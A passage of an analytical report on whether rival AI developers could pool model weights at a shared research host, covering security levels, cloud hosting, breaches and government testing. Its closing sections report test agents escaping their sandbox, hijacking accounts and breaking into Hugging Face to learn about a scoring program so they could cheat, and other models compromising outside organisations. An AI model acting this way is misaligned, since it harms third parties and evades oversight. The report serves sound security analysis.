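Thiergart and colleagues write for one organisation, and their draft leaves open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answer matters a great deal for pooling. If a rack is enough, five depositors could share almost everything. If each enclave needs a building, the shared host would need five separately secured buildings inside one perimeter, and the depositors would save on guards and not much else. The draft also leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression where secured areas share them.

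*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that the US standards agency NIST published in July, covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to other work. Guo and Tomlinson warn about breakout attacks, in which someone escapes from the software container meant to confine their program and reaches the underlying machine or a neighbour's memory. They also mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing. RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines would block much of this, but depositors then couldn't share the machines' cost.

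Even with separate machines, depositors may still share other systems. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone runs the models, the storage zone holds them, the access zone is where users log in, and the management zone is where administrators control accounts, schedule jobs and monitor for problems. A shared host could give each depositor its own computing and storage zones at a reasonable price. If it also gave each one its own login system and administrators, it would in effect be running five hosts. Much of the saving in staff comes from sharing the access and management zones, but a thief who takes over a shared management zone may not need a breakout. It is hard to see how a host could remove that shared weakness and keep most of the saving.

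Size also makes a data centre harder to secure. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres so large that hardware fails daily or even hourly, and say that this complexity makes it very hard to spot anomalies as they happen. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that monitoring tools that work on office networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems. It also says that the cost of lost computing time makes operators' decisions about containing a breach harder. A research host should have fewer of these problems, since it would be far smaller than a training site and have no paying customers waiting.

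But researchers' ordinary work can look strange to a security team. At SL4, RAND wants the team to match every communication to one of a small set of well-understood activities and investigate any that don't fit. This may be feasible at a company that mostly answers customers' questions. At a host where hundreds of people are running new kinds of experiments on five models with different software, the alarms could go off all day, and the team would have to ignore many of them or slow the research down.

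FAI found that, outside classified settings, existing rules for data centres rarely require enough protection against leaking signals. It recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven baseline until a proper standard exists, and the SL5 draft takes that approach.

### Which costs a shared host would spread

No one has published a price for any of this. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what an SL5 site would cost to build or run, and RAND mostly gives headcounts rather than dollar figures. The headcounts still allow a rough comparison.

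At SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. A developer with 4,000 employees would need 200, while a research host with 100 employees would need 24. At SL4, RAND suggests about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with state attackers. Five separate SL4 hosts would need about 500 security staff, at least 50 of them with that experience. One shared host might manage with about 100 staff, including ten with that experience, but RAND's numbers are for a single organisation, and a host holding weights for five developers could well need more.

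If each of these specialists cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), an SL4 team would cost $30 million a year, or $6 million for each of five depositors. But people with the right experience may be harder to find than the money.

| What the cost grows with | Examples | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Hardened building, guards, alarms, core security team, attack testing | Staff numbers at SL3 and SL4; no building or running costs |
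| Depositors | Separate machines or rooms, key handling, security review of each model's software | None |
| Researchers | Background checks, accounts, code review, secured places to work | Repeat checks every 13 to 18 months; no prices |
| Machines | Protected chips, inspections, shielded racks, encrypted links | Years of lead time for chips; no prices |

Pooling spreads only the costs in the top row, so the saving depends on how large they are compared with the rest. Suppose a site needs 100 people however many models it holds, plus 20 for each depositor. Five separate hosts would then employ 600 people and a shared host 200, a saving of two thirds. If a site instead needs 20 people plus 100 for each depositor, five separate hosts would still employ 600, but a shared host would employ 520, a saving of about 13%.

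Pooling probably saves little at SL1, the bottom of the scale. RAND notes that companies get many protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, so at this level they already share much of the cost with thousands of other customers. At SL4 and SL5, a small host would have to pay the full cost of the building and the specialist team, both of which are large expenses. Pooling would save the most at these levels, but they also have the strictest requirements for physical separation.

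The cost of giving researchers access is easy to underestimate. If 100 people each study three models at separate hosts, they need 300 accounts and perhaps 300 background checks, unless the hosts accept each other's checks. A shared host could vet each person once. But code review would take about as long either way, because someone has to check every experiment wherever it runs. At SL5, code review might become the largest item in the budget.

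Developers can also share some fixed costs without pooling their weights, so those savings don't count as a benefit of a shared building. RAND recommends developing a secure hardware device with an interface specialised for machine learning, and once someone has designed it, every company can buy one. A certified research interface or a common set of vetting rules could also be developed once and used by every company. Developers could also bargain with chip manufacturers as a group. The SL5 task force is already doing this kind of work across the industry.

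### One AGI project or several

The most relevant argument about concentration is in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers a much bigger merger than pooling weights in one facility. It asks whether western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) should be combined into a single project. Forethought presents it as a rough research note and isn't very confident in its conclusions. Most of it is about racing and the concentration of power, but one part is about weight theft.

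Forethought starts with the reasons a merger would make weights harder to steal if nothing else changed. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would be larger than any of the companies it replaced, so it could spend more on defence. It would probably also work closely with the US government and get access to the government's best security.

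But a single project might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier ones, which would give the defenders less time to prepare. Separate projects might also become more secure than they are now. The government could protect several companies or force them to meet a high standard, and new research could make strong security cheaper.

Forethought also questions whether a merger would give attackers fewer ways in. Some weaknesses depend on the number of projects, because each has its own security system, while others depend on the total number of people and buildings. If the merged project grew much larger than the separate companies would have been combined, it could give attackers more ways in.

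Forethought concludes that a single project's net effect on theft is unclear. The project would be harder to steal from, but attackers would be more motivated to try. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of either effect, and I don't see how it could have done so with any confidence.

Forethought also thinks centralising is more likely to keep models from other thieves than from China. If the weights become harder to steal, fewer groups will be able to steal them, so a merger should help against weaker thieves. But China has some of the most capable attackers, and it would have an especially strong motive because it would be racing against the merged project.

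A lot depends on whether a government could secure several companies about as well as one. A law passed by Congress to let AI companies use government vetting could cover five companies as easily as one, and the same is true of threat warnings and security standards. Thiergart and colleagues mention encryption devices and trusted chip suppliers that are normally open only to governments and their contractors, and a government could presumably extend those to several companies too. But experienced people assigned to one company are unavailable to the others, and by RAND's count, five companies at SL4 would need at least 50 people who have dealt with state attackers.

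### What carries over to a research host

Much of Forethought's case for centralising depends on the merger eliminating the separate companies' copies, which a shared host wouldn't do. A host also wouldn't reduce the number of models. A merged project might train one leading model where rivals would have trained five, but a shared host would hold all five.

A government that wants to keep these models out of foreign hands has to help secure five developers whatever researchers do. If it can't, a well-defended host won't keep the models safe. A government with the tools to secure the developers can probably help secure separate hosts too, so the main reason to prefer a shared host is then that it needs fewer scarce specialists.

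A research host would also have less of an advantage in resources than Forethought's merged project. The merged project would be bigger than any company that went into it, while the host would almost certainly be smaller and poorer than each of its depositors. The host might defend itself better than five even smaller hosts could, but there is no reason to assume it would be more secure than OpenAI or Google. It would also have to ask for government protection that a national AGI project would get more or less automatically.

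Like a national project, a shared facility could attract stronger attacks, at least from thieves who want the whole collection. Earlier attacks are less of a worry, because the facility can choose when to start holding valuable models. It could open with public models, let professional attackers test it for a year, and accept closed models only after the testers had failed to break in. A national project racing against China couldn't delay its most important work that way. But a patient intelligence service could use that year to get an agent hired, who would already be inside when the first closed model arrived.

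I doubt a host would grow large enough for its own staff to become the problem Forethought describes. The number of outside researchers is a bigger concern, because each one brings a computer, an employer and personal contacts that the host doesn't control. A successful host would attract more researchers every year.

Forethought's conclusion about weaker thieves mostly doesn't hold for a shared host, because the developers keep their own copies. Suppose criminals have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one of five developers, the same chance at any one separate outside host, and no chance at a strong shared host. These figures are invented and treat each site as independent. With no outside access, the chance that criminals steal at least one model is 9.6% a year. Five separate hosts raise it to 18.3%, while a shared host leaves it at 9.6%. A merged project with the same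 defences as the shared host would reduce it to zero, because there would be no weaker copy to steal. A strong shared host can therefore stop research access from making theft by criminals more likely, but the 9.6% will fall only if the developers improve their own security.

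## Commercial clouds and government sites that already run several developers' models

Some rival developers already keep closed models with the same host. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and each also runs a service that lets business customers use several developers' models through one account. These services are commercial, and their customers get roughly the same black-box access as anyone with an API key. But their security record is probably the closest evidence we have of how secure a shared research host would be.

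### The models each cloud serves

AWS's *Models at a glance* lists the models on Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division. They include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Amazon's own Nova models. Many of the others are open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal because their weights are already public. The only Google models listed are from its open-weight Gemma family, so Amazon doesn't have the closed Gemini models.

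Developers make their newest models available through Amazon. On 8 September, AWS announced that GPT-6 Astra was available on Bedrock and described it as OpenAI's most capable model to date (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Grok 4.6 had arrived three weeks earlier (*Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026).

Microsoft's service, Foundry, has two kinds of arrangement. In one, Microsoft sells models directly, including OpenAI's and a selection from Cohere, Mistral, xAI and others, and runs them in its own cloud, Azure. Microsoft tells customers worried about their data that these models have no contact with the developers' own services. The OpenAI models include GPT-6 Astra, which Microsoft began offering through a limited access programme.

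Claude works differently in Microsoft Foundry because Anthropic operates the service itself, on either Azure's machines or its own, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure. A customer who picks a Fable or Mythos model in Foundry logs in and pays through Microsoft, but the model runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic does let Amazon run Mythos 5.1 on Bedrock, and it hasn't explained why Foundry and Bedrock differ.

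Amazon has a similar pass-through product, Claude Platform on AWS, in which AWS handles access and billing while Anthropic runs the models. Requests may go to what AWS calls Anthropic's "primary cloud", so the infrastructure a developer uses to run its own models can be rented too.

Google offers other developers' models through Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Medium 3 among its partner models. A newer list in Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* adds Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Customers send their requests to Google, and Google's terms govern the data, which suggests that Google runs the models on its own machines. But Google's guide to partner models doesn't specify where the weights are stored or who can access them.

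| Service | Closed models from outside developers | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude, including Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1; GPT-6 Astra; Grok 4.7 | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Claude | Anthropic |
| Foundry, sold directly by Microsoft | OpenAI's models; some from xAI, Mistral and Cohere | Microsoft |
| Foundry, Claude hosted on Azure | Some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines |
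| Foundry, Claude hosted by Anthropic | All Claude models in Foundry, including Fable and Mythos | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure |
| Google Vertex AI | Claude, including Fable 5.1; Grok; Mistral | Apparently Google |

Amazon's Bedrock is the clearest case of a shared host, with recent leading models from three competing developers. Amazon also competes with those developers by selling its own Nova models. Google likewise hosts other developers' models while selling Gemini. The developers have evidently decided that the sales are worth the risk of leaving their weights with a competitor, but they might not accept the same risk for a research host that brings in no revenue.

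### Who can reach the weights

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world, and into accounts, which determine who may use which machines and files. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates a separate account for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates, and the developers can't access these accounts. When a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software that runs it into the account for that developer.

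Customers can only send requests and receive answers. A developer's staff can't get into even their own company's account, so a malicious employee couldn't use Bedrock to reach a rival's model. That is safer than the weakest-link arrangement in which every depositor has an administrator's login. But one Amazon team runs all the accounts, so someone who took over that team's systems might reach every developer's weights. AWS doesn't say there whether members of the team can read the weights, or whether two developers' models ever run on the same physical machine.

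The published promises mostly protect customers' prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* advertises "zero operator access", meaning Anthropic's staff can't reach the machines running the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* uses the same phrase for Bedrock as a whole, with exceptions. For example, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days by default, and its staff may read what an automated filter flags. Amazon doesn't pass this material to Anthropic.

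A depositor needs a different promise, that the host's own staff can't copy the depositor's weights. This promise is harder to make because the host's machines have to load the weights to run the model. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside the chip, may help. If Anthropic's staff can't access the machines on Bedrock, they also can't check for themselves what Amazon's staff do there.

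Microsoft's description of its safeguards is also written for customers. Microsoft says that the models it hosts are ordinary software running in virtual machines, simulated computers that can share one physical machine. This is meant to reassure customers that a model can't break out and read their files. Running the models this way also means that the protection of their weights depends partly on the same isolation that separates Azure customers from one another. Microsoft doesn't say in its data privacy guide which of its employees can access the weights.

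Commercial hosting also tends to multiply copies of the weights. Customers can call Claude on Bedrock from 27 regions, though many of these may only forward the request to another region. Seven, including Tokyo, Stockholm and Ireland, can handle a request without sending it elsewhere, so each presumably holds the weights of at least one Claude model. RAND advises keeping copies few and central, but Amazon has commercial reasons to spread them out, because customers want reliable service and some must keep their data in one country. A research host would be under less pressure to spread copies out.

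### Two faults that crossed customer boundaries

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China began using a stolen signing key to read email in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft used such keys to verify the identity of people logging in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the intrusion and reported in 2024 that the hackers had got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

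According to the Board, the hackers could have used the key and a second flaw to open essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and hadn't finished automating the job. When the Board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", and found that other large clouds had protections that Microsoft lacked.

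The Board also thought that cloud computing brings large benefits, but that so many organisations now depend on a few providers that those providers have become prime targets for hostile states. Anyone who compromises a provider is well placed to reach its customers. The Board recommended making providers more secure, with better handling of keys and better logs for customers, and didn't tell customers to go back to running their own servers.

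In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found the second fault, a flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft system that stores organisations' user accounts and checks their logins. The flaw, numbered CVE-2025-55241, would have let him act as any user, including a top administrator, in nearly any customer's directory. He could have read most of a directory's contents without leaving a trace in the victim's own logs. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

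No public evidence shows that either fault exposed model weights. Storm-0558 took email. A thief with an administrator's account in a developer's directory might have been able to control whatever that developer kept on Azure, but it isn't public whether the flaw could also have given access to the models Microsoft sells directly.

Both are examples of a common fault and were in the shared login system. Nobody had to break through the barriers between customers' machines. Giving each depositor separate machines wouldn't protect a research host against faults like these if everyone logged in through one system.

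Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox, and is known to have opened mailboxes at 22 organisations. The group was probably looking for particular people, and every extra victim made discovery more likely. A thief inside a research host would have less reason to be selective, because it might hold only five sets of weights, all of them valuable. Copying five models would still take longer than copying one, and a strict limit on outgoing data might give staff time to notice.

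Two faults in two years make very low estimates of the breach probability for weights harder to believe. They aren't enough to establish that probability, and attackers are known to have used only one of them. But anyone who claims that a new research host has a 1% annual chance of a break-in has to explain how it would avoid mistakes that one of the world's largest software companies made.

### What a large cloud can afford

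Large clouds have far more money and people for security than a research host could expect to have. In 2021 Microsoft pledged $20 billion for security over five years, and Google pledged $10 billion. In September 2024, after the Board's criticism, Microsoft said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on a company-wide security programme. If only 1% of that work also protected model weights, it would equal 340 full-time engineers, compared with the roughly 100 people RAND suggests at SL4.

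These figures overstate the advantage, because Microsoft's engineers have to protect office software, email and a huge number of old systems, while a research host could run a few hundred machines that all do similar work. The money also didn't prevent the 2023 intrusion, which happened two years into the five-year pledge. An organisation with fewer systems to protect might have noticed that one of its keys should have been retired two years earlier.

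A better argument for the large clouds is that they can detect new attacks sooner. Amazon runs a network of decoy computers called MadPot, which attackers mistake for real targets. In 2023 it reported that the decoys were recording more than 100 million interactions and probes a day. When Amazon detects a new attack on one decoy or customer, it can block that attack for its other customers. A research host sees only the attacks on itself, so it might learn of a new method only when it is attacked. It could buy warnings from security companies, or rent its machines from a cloud and benefit from the cloud's monitoring.

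Scale didn't help Microsoft much with Storm-0558, though. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 and told Microsoft. The department had written its own alert for unusual access to email, using detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences. It noticed what Microsoft had missed because it knew what normal use of its own mail looked like. A shared host could use the same advantage by giving each depositor a live record of every request that touches that depositor's weights.

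A cloud provider could also run the research service itself. Amazon's Bedrock already has copies of Claude, GPT-6 Astra and Grok, so researchers could study all three there without any developer giving its weights to another organisation. But researchers want to run their own code on a model's internals, while Bedrock's ordinary customers send prompts. Amazon would have to allow a new kind of access to the machines that hold the weights, and nobody can judge from Bedrock's record so far how safe that would be.

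RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines would also make it harder to use Bedrock for research. Amazon would probably need to set aside separate hardware, which would eliminate much of the saving.

### Whether a developer's promise covers the cloud's own staff

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with the release of Claude Opus 4. Under it, Anthropic promised to protect weights from criminals, corporate espionage teams and most employees, among others. The promise did not cover "sophisticated insiders" (people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights) or states that specifically target the company.

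Later that year, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to withstand attacks by corporate espionage teams. Weights can't be more secure than the company whose computers hold them. Amazon and Google run Claude on their own machines, and either could in principle assemble a corporate espionage team with help from employees with physical access to the hardware. The promise made no exception for cloud providers, and Habryka thought it very unlikely that Anthropic could stop such a team.

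Jason Clinton, a senior member of Anthropic's security staff, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

This reply did not settle whether ASL-3 covers theft by a cloud company that hosts Claude. Anthropic could argue that a cloud employee with access to the right machines is a sophisticated insider, whom the promise excludes. But Habryka was describing a company that decides to steal and then uses its own insiders. If the exclusion also covers that case, ASL-3 protects Claude from other companies' spies but not from those of the cloud companies that host it, which are best placed to steal it.

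Amazon and Google seem unlikely to organise a theft themselves. Both have invested billions in Anthropic, and a cloud provider caught stealing from one customer would scare off others. A single employee working for someone else is a more realistic danger. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of taking confidential AI material from the company.

A shared research host would face the same dispute with every depositor, because each developer has its own security standard and would have to say whether the host's administrators count as outsiders it must resist or as trusted insiders. An independent host would have no model of its own to improve with stolen weights. But it would have fewer other customers to lose than a commercial cloud, and it probably couldn't pay its staff as well, which might make them easier to bribe.

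### Government testers

The US government may also bring several developers' models together. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards for testing. The new agreements allow tests in classified environments.

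It is not public whether any developer gives CAISI its weights. Ordinary testing doesn't require it, because a developer can give testers private API access to a version with weaker safeguards. Classified testing is harder to do that way. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a tester inside one can't call a model on a developer's public servers. A copy would have to run inside a classified network, either in a government building or in one of the separate classified clouds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate for US agencies. If it ran in one of those clouds, companies that already hold some of the weights would hold another copy, and CAISI might never have the weights itself.

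A version with weaker safeguards is probably only slightly more valuable to a thief, who can remove the safety training from any stolen copy. Unreleased models matter more because they may be more capable than anything a rival can buy.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, goes further than CAISI's agreements. It creates a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack and defence. It asks participating developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

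Access for 30 days could mean a private API or a full copy of the model, and it isn't public which one the government will ask for. As of 13 October, the administration still hadn't released its framework (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share their models with other governments.

If the government does take copies, the time limit could reduce the risk a good deal. Suppose a government site has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, spread evenly over the year. A model that stays there for 30 days and is then deleted has a less than 0.2% chance of being stolen there. If developers released their models at different times, the site might hold only one or two at once, so a thief couldn't take everything in a single break-in. The calculation fails if a spy is already inside, because he could take each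 model as it arrived. Deletion also has to be complete, including backups.

The Federation of American Scientists thinks the NSA's director shouldn't be the only judge, and wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Assessing is a different job from storing weights, but these centres look more like the neutral third party in the pooling proposals than any cloud company does. If four of them each held copies of the weights, there would be four new targets.

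### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In one case a closed model's weights almost certainly moved to a government machine. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos has since run OpenAI's models on Venado.

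A computer can't run a model without the weights, so Venado must have at least a working copy while the model is in use, which means OpenAI provided more than API access. The announcement didn't say who controls the keys to that copy, whether the laboratory's administrators can read it, or how OpenAI would get it back, so it's unclear how much control OpenAI kept.

OpenAI's Los Alamos agreement shows that a leading developer will put closed weights on a machine it doesn't own if the site is secure enough. The laboratory already has armed guards and staff with security clearances, which a new research host would have to pay for or do without. But the agreement doesn't show that Anthropic or Google would put their weights on the same machine, or that OpenAI would want them there.

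Guards and clearances do not prevent every loss. In 2000, two hard drives with secret data on nuclear weapons disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier.

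## Failures at shared intermediaries in 2026

Hugging Face is the closest thing to a common repository of AI models. Companies, universities and hobbyists keep models, test data and software there. Much of it is public, but owners can restrict a file to approved users or keep it private. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers have each published an account of the break-in, so it's unusually well documented.

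### What the agents were after

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string, or flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The test was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but the agents got out and then got into Hugging Face.

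Hugging Face concluded that the OpenAI agent attacked it to steal a test's solutions and cheat, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI gave the same motive in its first public statement.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They were working for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake.

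Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get information about that program. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents could already have cheated with the flags they had.

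Attackers act on a guess about what a shared host holds, so a developer that deposits only old models could still attract thieves who think the new ones are there.

### What they reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several of the company's credentials (the passwords and digital keys its services use). In its later timeline, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the test.

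The agents got much further into Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

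Some internal barriers held. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, though the agents opened one stored secret that contained 136 keys. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that network restrictions kept the agents out of the site's main database.

None of these accounts reports that the agents took private or restricted weights. If the five datasets were the only customer content they accessed, they took no such weights. Hugging Face also says no other "customer-facing models" were affected, but that phrase may not cover private models. Its conclusions depend on the logs its investigators examined, and it isn't publicly known whether the agents had enough access to open a private model.

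OpenAI also found that the agents had copied some of the private data into public repositories on Hugging Face to pass it along. The agents encrypted at least one of these files first. An intruder could therefore expose stolen weights to strangers without intending to publish them.

### Two months of probing

Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, when automated monitoring connected several suspicious signals. The company cut the agents off on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

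OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found another. He told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for ways in, but saw no sign that they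 had succeeded in May.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Created a repository and a small program on Hugging Face, using other people's credentials | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet use around this time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
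| 4–5 July | Overloaded a service inside OpenAI that they had taken over | OpenAI, which shut the service down and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

The May probing came almost two months before the July break-in, and Wiedermann-Moeller identified it about four months after it happened. OpenAI's August report mentioned that an agent used an exposed credential on 13 May to look for a protein data file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the report described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. It says the 26 May activity came from unrelated work and that it has no evidence of a link to the break-in.

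Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the May activity could have prevented the July attack. That's plausible but hard to establish, since OpenAI's staff saw stronger signs in June and early July and let the testing continue.

### A host inherits its depositors' enemies

The agents targeted Hugging Face to get material about one test, but customers who had nothing to do with the test were also put at risk. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. A facility holding several developers' weights would have the same problem, because anyone with a reason to attack one developer would have a reason to attack the facility.

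The contest formula from earlier, A / (A + D), gives an idea of who gains and who loses. In an invented example, five developers use separate hosts, each with a defence of 10. Four hosts face an attack effort of 1, and the fifth faces 6 because its developer has angered a foreign government. The chance of a break-in is 9.1% at each of the first four hosts and 37.5% at the fifth.

If the five developers pool everything, they have a defence of 50 against an attack effort of 10, and the chance of a break-in is 16.7%. If thieves who get in always take all five models, pooling cuts the fifth developer's risk by more than half but nearly doubles everyone else's. Expected model thefts rise from 0.74 to 0.83 a year, even if attackers don't try harder for the bigger prize.

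The result changes if thieves take only the model they came for. If each attacker's share of successful break-ins is proportional to its effort, and a thief who came for another developer's model also takes a quiet developer's model with probability q, the quiet developer's risk at the shared host is (1 + 9q) / 60.

| Chance that a thief also takes a model he didn't come for | Quiet developer's risk | Fifth developer's risk |
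|---|---|---|
| Separate hosts, so the question doesn't arise | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Shared host, 0% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Shared host, 50% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Shared host, 100% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

A quiet developer therefore gains from pooling only if thieves who came for something else leave its model behind at least half the time. OpenAI's agents apparently left most customers' files alone, but they were taking a hacking test, and other companies' models were no use to them for that. A spy looking for weights would have less reason to leave the other four models behind. Tenant isolation and a tight limit on outgoing data would make the extra models harder to take, and quiet developers would benefit most from both.

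Low-profile developers might also object to paying the same fee as a developer with powerful enemies. The host could charge that developer more, but it would need to know who was targeting each developer, and the developers may not know themselves.

A research host can avoid some of this risk by keeping test answers and scoring programs elsewhere. The material that attracted the agents was about a test, and a research host would run many such tests on the models it held. Storing the answers and scoring programs elsewhere would give those models one less reason to attack the host.

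### How far Hugging Face resembles a research host

Hugging Face, which CBS News describes as a hub for openly sharing models, accepts files from strangers and processes them automatically. The company says the intrusion began in that processing. A research host could refuse files from strangers, but it would still have to run programs written by its approved researchers. Hugging Face was not designed to keep out a state intelligence service, so the break-in is weak evidence about how often thieves would get into a host built to SL4.

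The attackers also differed from state hackers. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from four and a half days, which is a lot of activity for monitoring software to notice, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion over a weekend. An intelligence service would probably work more slowly and hide better, so Hugging Face might have taken far longer to find it. It might also be after the weights themselves.

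### One contractor and three developers

The company Irregular builds environments in which AI developers test their models' hacking skills. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet during its tests and compromised outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). None of the three developers reported losing weights.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. The earliest was in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September the company had found a fourth incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four had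 happened in tests built by the same contractor.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each blamed a misconfiguration. Anthropic said it had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it. OpenAI said Irregular had notified it of an incident on 29 July. It blamed a misconfigured test environment, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, and added that the made-up name of a target happened to match a real website, which its model then attacked.

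Irregular replied that this wasn't "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no "current open issues", according to Semafor. In a later post-mortem, it said it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access and argued that fully testing models' abilities requires such access, CyberScoop reported. The post-mortem didn't give the total number of incidents, and security experts complained that it left key questions unanswered, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

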